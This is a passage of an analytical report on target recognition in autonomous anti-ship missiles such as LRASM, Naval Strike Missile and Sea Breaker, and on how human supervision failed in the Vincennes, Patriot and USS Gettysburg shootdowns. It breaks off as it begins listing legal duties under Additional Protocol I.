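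The military announced "technical investigations" and asked people not to speculate, but no findings seem to have appeared since. Iranian sources disagreed about whether the ship survived. DW's *Iran missile strikes own ship* (2020) cites state media as saying it sank, whereas the army said it was back at the shore. These reports don't explain how the Noor's seeker selects a target, and sound public evidence on target recognition in Chinese missiles is hard to find.

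### Three other ships in the circle

At 300 metres a second, the frigate's missile needs 667 seconds, or about 11 minutes, to cover 200 kilometres. A warship doing 15 metres a second can move 10 kilometres in that time. If the crew has no idea which way it will go, it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres:

π × 10² ≈ 314 km²

If there is one other vessel per 100 square kilometres, the circle contains about three ships besides the target. In a strait with ten times the traffic, it contains about 31.

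The delay starts when the patrol aircraft last saw the warship, so if the report is five minutes old at launch, the radius grows to 14.5 kilometres and the circle holds between six and seven other vessels. A longer range also enlarges the circle, because its area grows with the square of the flight time. Eurasia Review's *U.S. Navy Plans Ship-Killing Missiles For B-52 Fleet* gives LRASM's range as more than 200 nautical miles, or 370 kilometres. A flight of that length at the same speed takes over 20 minutes, and the circle then holds about 11 other vessels.

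The full circle is a worst case. Ships mostly keep to their course, and a crew that knows the warship's heading can predict its position much more precisely. But if the people aboard the warship have noticed the patrol aircraft, they have a good reason to turn.

### Who effectively picks the ship

Several arrangements can improve the odds, and each gives a different person more say over which ship the missile hits. The table below assumes that the warship is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, that other vessels are scattered at random, and that the missile picks at random among the objects that fit its profile. The recognition rates are invented. The strict recogniser accepts the warship 90% of the time and any other vessel 5% of the time, while the loose one accepts them 99% and 30% of the time, respectively.

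| Arrangement | Hits the chosen warship | Hits another vessel | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ship in the full circle | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Search radius cut to 5 km | 17% | 48% | 34% |
| New position sent with 60 km to go | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Full circle, loose recogniser | 64% | 35% | Under 1% |
| Full circle, strict recogniser | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| Strict recogniser, no attack if two objects pass | 77% | 1% | 22% |

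In the first row, the crew has really chosen a patch of sea. Which ship in it gets hit is mostly chance.

Shrinking the search area protects the vessels outside it, but the warship may be outside it too. If the radius is halved without a better prediction of the warship's position, the warship will be outside the area three times in four, and any ship the missile then finds will be the wrong one. A smaller area helps much more when the crew has a reason to expect the warship there.

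A data link works better because it gives the missile a more recent position for the warship. If the update arrives when the missile has 60 kilometres to go, the warship can move only 3 kilometres before the missile arrives. Whoever sends the update in effect chooses the target, even if an officer on the frigate launched the missile. The sender must still be watching the warship, and if they are looking at the wrong radar contact, the update will send the missile to the wrong ship. The signal must also reach the missile. A missile flying at 5 metres drops below the frigate's horizon after about a minute and a half, so the update would have to come through an aircraft or a satellite.

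When a missile uses a recognition threshold, more of the decision is made by the people who described the target and set the threshold, perhaps years earlier and in another country. The launching officer may have seen neither the description nor the threshold. The risk of accepting a wrong ship rises with traffic. In the busy strait with 31 other vessels, even the strict recogniser would accept at least one of them 79% of the time. Lookalikes raise the risk further, since a coastguard cutter built on the same hull as the warship might be accepted half the time instead of 5%.

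The last row adds an abort rule, so the missile attacks nothing if more than one object matches the target. Hits on other vessels fall from 8% to about 1%, but the missile aborts more often when the warship is there. A commander whose own ships are in danger may not accept that, so the commander should decide whether to use the rule, rather than having it set by default at the factory.

A person can also abort the attack, provided the link carries a picture as well as a position. If the seeker gets a usable image 9 kilometres from the ship, the operator has 30 seconds to look at it, decide and send the order.

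### LRASM

The fullest official account of a missile that recognises ships comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), LRASM flies to an initial point using GPS, then uses its own sensors to locate and identify the target and guide itself to it. LRASM is already fielded, and the report shows that the manufacturer is not the only source for the claim that it identifies targets on board.

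It is less clear how well LRASM identifies ships. The US Navy fielded the current version in November 2023, before dedicated operational testing began in July 2024, according to DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*. In March 2024 the Navy fired four missiles at a moving target at sea. Results from that year showed that LRASM could hit its target in benign conditions. The Navy fired seven more in March 2025. DOT&E calls that test more stressing and realistic than the earlier ones, but still describes the conditions of the flight tests so far as benign.

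Simulations cover harsher conditions, but the Navy had not finished validating them. DOT&E considered the data too limited to assess effectiveness and planned to put its full assessment in a classified report. Neither public entry mentions civilian ships near the target, and a recognition test without such ships provides little evidence about the second column of the table.

It is also unclear whether LRASM uses machine learning to recognise targets. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force orders artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled anti-ship missiles with imaging infrared sensors* uses the term AI in its headline, but DOT&E's entries on the missile do not. Hindustan Times' *US B-2 bombers equipped with LRASM* (2026) describes a missile that searches for and categorises targets using a built-in threat library, receives updates by data link and cooperates with other LRASMs. The library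 could hold signatures to compare with the sensor data, or it could be the data used to train a model.

The Navy planned to have the next version, C-3, in early service by September 2026. It will have an improved library and a link that works beyond line of sight, both of which could change who picks the ship.

A software upgrade can change the missile in the meantime. BAE Systems, which makes LRASM's radio-frequency sensor, says it has delivered better capabilities through a software upgrade alone, after extensive verification tests, according to Naval Today's *BAE Systems completes RF sensor deliveries for LRASM* (2026). The company does not say whether the upgrade affects recognition. If an upgrade did, two missiles with the same name and hardware could accept different ships as targets, much as two Aegis ships with different weights files could differ. An assessor should ask which software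 and which library were used in a test.

### Naval Strike Missile

Norway's Naval Strike Missile, made by Kongsberg, uses an infrared camera. Before launch, the crew stores instructions in the missile. A Kongsberg briefing (2014) lists zones where the missile may and may not attack, and a maximum search area. Kongsberg's *Air Launched Naval Strike Missile* (2023), a data sheet for the helicopter and drone version, adds recognition criteria as specific as one class of ship. After launch, the seeker locates, recognises and classifies a target by itself.

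DOT&E confirms that the US Navy's ship-launched version needs no support from the firing unit after launch, so the settings at launch may be the last human input. Kongsberg said in a 2014 briefing that a related missile for the F-35 fighter would have a data link, and that the Naval Strike Missile could get one later. A buyer therefore needs to ask whether a particular version has a data link and whether that link can be used to stop an attack.

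The same briefing claims a "close to zero probability" of inadvertently attacking a civilian ship. *Naval Strike Missile (NSM)*, a current Kongsberg product page, goes further and says recognition "ensures" the correct target. Kongsberg reports that firings in 2012 and 2013 tested recognition and whether the missile respected a no-attack zone.

Neither claim includes a traffic density, so "close to zero" has no clear meaning. With a false acceptance rate of 0.5% per vessel, the chance of accepting at least one other ship is about 1.6% in the original circle and 15% in the busy strait. A no-attack zone over a ferry lane may protect the ferries better than any improvement in the recogniser, as long as they stay in the lane and the missile's navigation is accurate.

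Independent evidence will probably remain scarce. DOT&E says that three live flights in fiscal year 2021 showed potential, but that the Navy has not fully characterised the capability. In July 2025 the office stopped overseeing the system's operational testing, so it will not assess the system's effectiveness. The Navy plans to finish that testing itself in fiscal year 2027.

### Sea Breaker

The boldest and least supported claims are those for Sea Breaker, a missile from the Israeli company Rafael. Rafael says the missile uses AI to recognise targets on land and at sea. Israel Hayom (2021) reports that it can tell enemy targets from civilian assets, and quotes a company source as saying "in the end it's an autonomous missile". The same source said that a person can use a communications channel to stop the attack, change the target or abort the mission. C4ISRNET's *Rafael combines AI and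 automatic target recognition in new Sea Breaker missile* (2021) also mentions a link for human decision-making and the ability to abort in mid-flight.

The two descriptions are compatible, because a weapon under supervision is still autonomous. But the value of an order to stop depends on what the operator sees, how long the link lasts and what the missile does if it loses the link. It could continue toward its last target, search for one or abandon the attack, and Rafael's public claims do not make clear which.

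Egozi's *AI-Enhanced Sea Breaker Missile Brings Autonomous Precision Strike to GNSS-Denied Seas* reports a later upgrade that Rafael says improves recognition in severe conditions and without satellite navigation. No public trial gives an error rate for either version, so the recognition function is claimed but not publicly verified.

### Matching a picture or learning a category

A missile can recognise a ship in two ways. In image matching, someone prepares a template of a particular class of ship, and software measures how well the seeker's picture fits it. Learned recognition uses a classifier trained on labelled pictures.

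In 2014 Kongsberg described matching images against a library of target templates. Staff could make a template from a photograph, a line drawing, a silhouette or an infrared image, even a picture from a standard reference book on ships. The company may have changed its method since. *Rafael unveils Sea Breaker AI missile with 300 km range*, in Globes, quotes Rafael's description of "deep-learning and big data-based scene-matching", which seems to combine image matching with deep learning. Scene matching usually means comparing the view with a stored picture of a place. That makes sense for a target in a harbour or on a coast, but open water has no fixed scene, so a ship there needs some other method.

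People can inspect a template just as they can a written rule, so an officer may notice that someone has loaded the one for the wrong frigate. A template also works for a ship that has rarely been photographed. But it depends on the picture it was made from, and a ship with a new mast or containers on its deck may no longer match. A learned model may cope better with such changes if its training pictures included them, but like other learned classifiers, it is weak at recognizing ships missing from those pictures.

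Neither method establishes who owns the ship. Two navies may sail the same class, and a match to that class can't distinguish between their ships. The missile's recognition is therefore a weaker check than the crew's original identification, which it appears to repeat, because it covers only the ship's type and the crew's identification also included the owner.

An assessor can often tell whether a missile uses matching or a learned classifier by asking what it takes to add a new ship. Needing only one picture and a few hours suggests matching, while needing thousands of labelled pictures and retraining suggests a learned classifier. Some systems are hybrids, in which a model learns how to compare pictures in general and then needs only one picture of each new ship, but the maker should be able to say which method a missile uses.

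### Semi-autonomous or autonomous?

A flight test of LRASM started a public argument that remains unresolved. According to the New York Times article *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014), pilots aboard a B-1 bomber first directed the missile. Halfway to its destination, it broke off communication and "decided which of three ships to attack". It hit an unmanned freighter.

A 2012 Pentagon directive distinguished semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a human operator chooses, from fully autonomous ones, which can search for and attack targets on their own. A longer copy of Markoff's article, *pick whom to kill* (2014), reports the Pentagon's position that LRASM was only semi-autonomous. Stanford CIS's *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* reproduces a passage in which Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on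 military robots, asked whether humans designate the targets or the systems decide automatically what is a target.

The public description of the test doesn't show whether the crew or the missile chose the target. The crew may have loaded a description of the freighter, which the missile then picked out from two other ships, or the missile may have been free to select any of the three. In Lockheed Martin's account of another test that autumn, published in Al Defaiya's *Lockheed Martin Conducts Second LRASM Flight Test* (2013), LRASM "identified the target", which suggests that only one ship was the correct target.

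The manufacturer's wording does little to clarify how autonomous LRASM is. The 2013 release called it "an autonomous, precision-guided anti-ship standoff missile". Later wording in Defence Blog's *Lockheed Martin’s long range anti-ship missile marks sixth successful flight mission* is almost the same but omits "autonomous", and The Debrief quotes a description of the missile as "semi-autonomous". None of these texts indicates a change in the missile that would explain the different labels.

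The difference between choosing a ship and finding it again supports the Pentagon's position. Before launch, the crew identifies a particular warship and checks the law and the rules of engagement. Finding that ship again involves no new decision about who may be attacked, however advanced the missile's sensors are. By contrast, a loitering weapon such as Israel's Harpy is launched without a particular target and waits for any radar of the right kind to switch on.

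The problem with this argument is that it relies on the crew's intent. By that standard, the missile in the first row of the table is semi-autonomous, even though it hits the chosen ship less than a third of the time. For the sailors on the other ships, the seeker selected the target. If the missile were classified by its likely results instead, it would be semi-autonomous in an empty ocean and autonomous in a crowded strait. That is awkward for a procurement office that wants one label, but it seems closer to the truth, and Patriot's category already changes with its mode of use.

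What the missile may do when the chosen ship isn't there matters more than the label:

| What the crew authorised | If the chosen ship has gone | Who picks the ship that gets hit |
|---|---|---|
| One ship, with no substitute | The missile attacks nothing | The crew, apart from recognition errors |
| Any of three ships the crew has identified | It takes another of the three | The crew approves all three; the missile picks one |
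| Any ship of one class | It may take a sister ship nobody has identified | The crew picks the class; the missile picks the ship |
| Any large ship in an area | It takes whatever fits | The missile |

The second arrangement is still reasonably close to human selection, because a person has checked every ship that the missile may hit. In the third, the missile may hit a ship that nobody has checked. By SIPRI's definition, a missile that may hit an unidentified sister ship selects its own target and is autonomous, even if the crew had a particular ship in mind when they launched it.

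One missile can allow several of these arrangements. Kongsberg's briefing includes both fully planned missions and an emergency launch along a bearing with no target data. For the emergency launch, the crew chooses a direction and some standing settings, and the seeker has to find and select the target.

A maker that calls its missile semi-autonomous should be willing to demonstrate this in a trial without a warhead. The crew designates a ship, which then leaves the search area while a similar ship stays. If the missile attacks the similar ship, the crew did not choose the target.

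## How human supervision has failed in incidents and experiments

A person who approves or supervises a shot is a safeguard only if they notice a mistake in time and act on it. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, on its captain's decision, shot down an Iranian airliner. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. Armed forces have published at least part of their findings on all four shootdowns.

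As far as the public record shows, Aegis and Patriot were applying rules and settings that people had written, and none of those findings lists machine learning as a cause. The cases still matter for learned systems because an officer looking at a hostile symbol is in much the same position whether a rule or a classifier produced it.

### The recordings from USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the ship hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US investigation, had the ship's data tapes as well as the crew's testimony. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran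 Air Flight* (1988) compares the two and shows where the crew's beliefs differed from the data.

The radar worked well. It picked up the airliner 87 kilometres away, just after take-off, and tracked it throughout. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily, staying inside a civilian airway and transmitting the civilian transponder code the airport had given it.

The crew misidentified the aircraft within about three minutes. The ship's identification supervisor challenged it electronically, using equipment set to receive replies from a particular distance. The setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved, and he left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. The equipment registered a military code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor reported on the ship's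 internal circuit that the aircraft was a possible F-14, and another crew member labeled it an F-14 on the large screen.

One officer saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody changed the aircraft's label.

The crew then treated the aircraft's failure to answer repeated radio warnings as evidence that it was hostile, but their own misidentification had helped cause the silence. Several warnings went out on a military frequency and addressed an "Iranian F-14" or "Iranian fighter", so an airline pilot would have had no reason to reply even if he had heard them. Others went out on the civilian distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor during the climb.

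In the last minute, with the aircraft less than 28 kilometres away, a petty officer began reporting that it was losing height, although his own console showed it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also thought a simpler explanation was possible, that the petty officer read out the falling range and his listeners mistook it for altitude.

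The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the true altitude. The captain's large screens could not display altitude. Even on a console, someone had to compare two altitude readings to know whether the aircraft was climbing. According to the taped figures, it was gaining about 9 metres a second, so two readings ten seconds apart would have differed by about 90 metres.

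The captain had known about the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and for most of that time he was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of US Central Command, estimated that the captain effectively had less than a minute to decide.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have kept its earlier designation of "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

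Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, and it may well describe the rules correctly. But it weakens the idea that the captain's decision was a safeguard. If an approaching aircraft counts as hostile until someone proves otherwise, and nobody can prove it in four minutes, the person with the firing key can do little to protect an airliner that doesn't answer its radio.

The frigate USS Sides, about 33 kilometres from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft. Two of her crew recalled judging it a civilian flight and said they had told an officer, who did not remember hearing this. Her captain considered the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because he thought an F-14 could do little against ships. He may therefore have believed it was an F-14 and still been right not to treat it as a threat. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the Vincennes,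 since the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading towards her.

The crew's recent experience was also misleading. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. Crews therefore had little practice at recognising an airliner that looked suspicious.

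This is the US military's account of its own ship, and Iran did not supply the flight recorder or the wreckage. The taped altitudes and transponder codes are still strong evidence, because they contradict the ship's own crew and match the civilian code and climb that the frigate's crew reported. The investigation's conclusion that Iran shared the responsibility deserves more caution.

### Patriot and the two friendly jets

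On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was heading straight for the battery. The Tornado did not respond to the friend-or-foe challenge. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

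The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data from their system, whereas here the error came from the software. Its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many types found around the world, and an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had.

The lack of a friend-or-foe reply seems to have counted twice. The software used it as one of the features for classifying a track as a missile, and it was also the evidence the crew had for judging whether that classification was right. To an officer, the missile symbol and the missing reply look like two pieces of evidence, but they overlap heavily.

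The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The missile battery also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure would presumably have prevented both replies.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew's only contact with headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence thought a wider view of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. They had to judge the track almost alone, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

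*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's inquiry concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew complied with the rules, but it listed those rules among the contributory factors. A finding that everyone followed procedure therefore offers an assessor little reassurance.

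Much less is public about the second shootdown, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that April. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, says that Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. That must have been the F/A-18, because the Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. The confusion between "ready" and an order to fire that the Center for a New American Security described appears to have occurred in this case. If so, it is unclear whether anyone knowingly approved the shot. In its public summary, the board gives no decision time and warns that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes.

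The board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It thought this design would suit heavy missile attacks. But Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles during the war, and the board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, if the software correctly labelled every missile and mislabelled one sortie in 4,000, about half of its missile identifications would be wrong. The crews' trust in the software may have been reasonable for the war they had trained for, but it was badly misplaced in the war they fought.

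### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first hit one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

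The ship had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Earlier that night the Houthis had fired real ones, along with drones, and observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

Several sources that could have corrected the label were weak or missing. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on repeated losses of Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship's friend-or-foe equipment failed intermittently and sometimes showed old replies. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

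The crew on duty did not know that the friend-or-foe equipment was failing, so a jet that appeared not to respond looked suspicious, much as the Tornado had. The fault was probably in the aircraft in the Tornado's case and was on the ship in the Gettysburg's, but neither display showed the crew that the identification check had not worked properly.

The captain decided to fire. The investigators judged his decision against everything available to him, so they did not accept bad equipment as an excuse. They called the decision "neither responsible nor prudent" and found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

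The published accounts don't give the time he had to decide. After he decided, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", yet the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The second jet survived because the missile missed.

The Navy's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), gives a narrower explanation. It lists a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group, but leaves out the equipment faults. That omission is hard to justify, since a senior officer told reporters that the friend-or-foe problem affected other ships too, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies after the incident. The released investigation is heavily redacted, so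 outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave to the equipment compared with the crew.

| Shootdown | What the sensors showed | What the crew had on the label | Who decided, and how quickly | Main causes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | "F-14", from a code wrongly matched to the track | The captain, in under a minute at the end | Stress, unchecked reports, little time |
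| Tornado, 2003 | A descending aircraft with no friend-or-foe reply | Anti-radiation missile, from the software | The battery crew, in about one minute | Broad criteria, training, transponder fault, poor communications |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not public in any detail | Ballistic missile, from the software | The battery; time not published | A long chain of failures, not fully established |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | Incomplete data, with faulty friend-or-foe equipment | "Unknown", then cruise missile | The captain; time not published | Poor awareness, weak backup, little joint training, equipment faults |

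### What experiments add

Four shootdowns can show how supervision fails but not how often, because there is usually no investigation when an officer doubts a label, holds fire and turns out to be right. The public knows about the third jet that the Gettysburg targeted only because the ship had hit another one.

Inquiries also depend on people's memories of terrible events. Several people on the Vincennes remembered the airliner being at 7,800 feet (about 2,400 metres) around the time of the shot. It was at that height only after the missiles had struck, as it fell into the sea. Without the tapes, the investigators might have believed these accounts.

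Experiments can measure error rates because the researcher knows the right answer and can give only some participants an automated aid. In the classic study, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, participants who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without an aid. Participants also followed wrong recommendations from the aid when accurate instruments in front of them showed something else.

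The 38-point gap is large, but it applies only to the moments when the aid failed. A good aid may still reduce mistakes overall if it rarely fails. The participants were also students with little at stake, while a ship's crew has practised for months and may die if it guesses wrong. It isn't obvious whether those differences make a crew more or less likely to catch the aid's errors. Fear can make people check more carefully, but on the Vincennes it seems to have had the opposite effect.

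Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied this research to time-critical military decisions in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in fast-changing settings such as military command, where no decision aid is perfectly reliable. Her argument fits the Tornado case better than the fastest missile attacks, because an officer who has no time to look for contradictory information won't find it at a lower level of automation either.

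*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the frigate crew's problem. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They then received suggestions, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent. If the same link between knowledge and reliance holds for military crews, a short familiarisation course could make automation bias worse by moving people from no knowledge to a little.

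The study's participants were members of the public answering a survey, without the pressure of an approaching missile or a commanding officer waiting for an answer. The study is good evidence that background and expectations affect how people use an AI label, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in an operations room.

### People also make mistakes without automation

A defender of automation can reply that people misidentify aircraft without any help from software, and the Vincennes is the best example. The crew believed one another over the ship's computer, so automation bias does not explain the misidentification. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer.

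In another incident from the 2003 war, a human error followed a software error. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* says a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a second American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. According to the Defense Science Board, those aboard the aircraft believed the battery was an enemy one.

Waiting to fire can also be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the same waters. The US Navy then gave its commanders clearer authority to fire first, and Fogarty listed the memory of that attack among the reasons the captain of the Vincennes fired.

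The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that an automatic Vincennes would have spared the airliner. Crowe pointed out that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type. It had the airliner's altitude, speed, course and civilian code, but any aircraft can send a civilian code. If Aegis had followed a rule to engage any closing track that was "assumed hostile" and ignored warnings within 37 kilometres, it would have fired about a minute and a half before the captain did. A rule that excluded climbing aircraft in an airway would have saved everyone aboard, but might also have protected an attacker flying the same way.

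General advice to trust or distrust automation would have prevented at most one of these shootdowns, because the Vincennes crew trusted their system too little and the Patriot crew trusted theirs too much. Both crews needed evidence that did not depend on the label given to the aircraft, and someone assigned to look at it.

### Training, displays, second checks and more time

Training can make supervision worse if it teaches the wrong skills. Patriot crews had practised recognising generic threats more than spotting false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened. The psychologist who described his work with Patriot in a 2017 CNAS publication found that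 the human side of automation was often the hardest part to resolve.

High readiness scores give little assurance that a crew will identify targets correctly. The Vincennes deployed with the top rating for training, and her crew had completed three exercises on the rules of engagement in the weeks before entering the Gulf. Fogarty recommended that in some live-firing exercises, a share of the incoming drones should fly like airliners and send civilian codes. A crew could then fail by shooting at the wrong object, which is hardly possible in a normal missile exercise.

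Some experimental evidence supports training people about automation bias. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) found that such training reduced the number of wrong recommendations people followed, but not the number of events they missed when the aid gave no alert. This suggests that training may help a frigate officer reject a false hostile label, but may be less help in noticing a missile that the system never labels hostile.

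The Vincennes investigation recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens. Crowe wanted them to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which would have spared the crew from comparing two numbers. Both changes are sensible, but the investigation did not test them, and the adviser didn't look at the console that already showed him the altitude. The Gettysburg incident suggests that a screen that shows "no reply" should also show whether the equipment that sends the query is working.

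A second person helps less than one might expect. In the same experiment, teams of two were as likely as individuals to miss events and to follow wrong instructions from the automation. On the Vincennes, three other people supported the report that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently. The officer who should have separately checked the air picture was inexperienced, and Crist thought this removed a double check on the reports reaching the captain.

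The second check that might have worked was the crew of another ship, the Sides, who had their own radar, were under less pressure and did not hear the petty officer's shouted reports of a descent. But an officer on the Sides remembered first noticing the problem after the Vincennes had already announced that the track was an F-14. A navy that wants a useful second opinion should ask for it before sharing its own identification of the track.

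Working together beforehand may matter as much as formal procedures. Investigators found that the Gettysburg had operated with her strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A crew that has rarely worked with the carrier's aircraft has little sense of what a normal return to the ship looks like on its screens. The equipment was also failing, however, so it is hard to know how much the lack of practice contributed.

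The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited longer before firing. The British inquiry thought the software would then have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A few seconds' delay can carry little risk when the target is an aircraft about to turn, but it might have killed the crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

On the Vincennes, extra time made things worse. The captain's adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 37 kilometres away. The captain waited, because the ship had detected none of the electronic signals he expected from an attacker, and fired at about half that distance. During the extra minute and a half, he received the false reports that the aircraft was diving towards him. If he had looked at a console himself, or sent someone to look, the delay might have saved the airliner. Extra time only helps if someone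 uses it to get new information. On the Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed after the mistake without an order to stop.

### Signs that approval has become nominal

A navy can keep a person in the loop for years without learning whether that person ever stops a mistake. It can find most of the warning signs before a mistaken shootdown by checking the combat system's logs and running a few well-designed exercises.

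Review time is the easiest part of supervision to measure. An assessor can list what an officer is supposed to check before approving a shot, time a competent officer doing those checks without pressure, and compare the result with the approval times in the logs. If checking the altitude properly requires two readings ten seconds apart, an officer who approved after four seconds did not do that check. The approval may still have been right, perhaps because a colleague had been watching the altitude, but then the log should identify that colleague.

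Average review times can hide the problem. Suppose officers take 30 seconds over each shot in a quiet exercise and three seconds in a raid. The average may look acceptable even though human review effectively disappears in the raid, when the software has the most tracks to confuse. Review times should therefore be sorted by the number of tracks on the screen.

The navy can use a near-total acceptance rate to estimate how many mistakes officers miss once it knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose tests show that 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are mistaken, and officers reject only five of 1,000. Even if all five rejections were justified, the officers must have approved 45 of the 50 mistakes.

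Planting mislabelled tracks in exercises gives a more direct answer, even with few tracks. If officers catch none of 20, the navy can be 95% confident that they catch fewer than about 14% of such mistakes. The tracks must resemble mistakes the software actually makes. A Patriot exercise based on the Tornado shootdown would include a friendly aircraft descending towards its base with a failed transponder, and the crew should not know it is coming.

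The most serious sign is that the officer has no independent information. An assessor can check for this by asking what on the screen would look different if the label were wrong. For the Patriot crew, the answer was probably very little, because they had only the software's symbol and a missing reply that the software had already taken into account. On the Vincennes, the answer was the altitude, which was available but not on the screen the captain was using. A new display would have helped the captain, but the Patriot crew needed a working link to someone with a different view of the sky.

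Supervision also depends on whether officers can refuse a recommendation in practice. Officers will tend to approve if they have to justify every refusal but no approval, or if their rules treat an unidentified track as hostile until someone clears it. An assessor can ask when a crew last refused a recommendation in an exercise, and what then happened to the track and to the officer. If nobody can remember a refusal, the software may be excellent, but the navy has no evidence that its crews would reject a wrong recommendation.

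Checking any of this requires a record of what the deciding officers looked at. Investigators used tapes from the Vincennes to reconstruct every button press by many of the console operators. They could not do the same for the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer, because the computers behind those positions provided no extractable data. A buyer should ask whether a modern system records which data the approving officer opened before the shot, and for how long.

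## Which legal duties fall at which stage

The law of armed conflict requires certain checks before and during an attack. No treaty in force requires armed forces to keep a human in the loop, and lawyers disagree about whether a machine may carry out these checks. The stage of the last human decision matters because some checks are impossible until a person or machine has picked the object that the weapon will hit.

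### Five duties and the people who owe them

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. In plain words, an attacker has five duties:

- Distinguish: aim only at enemy fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time.
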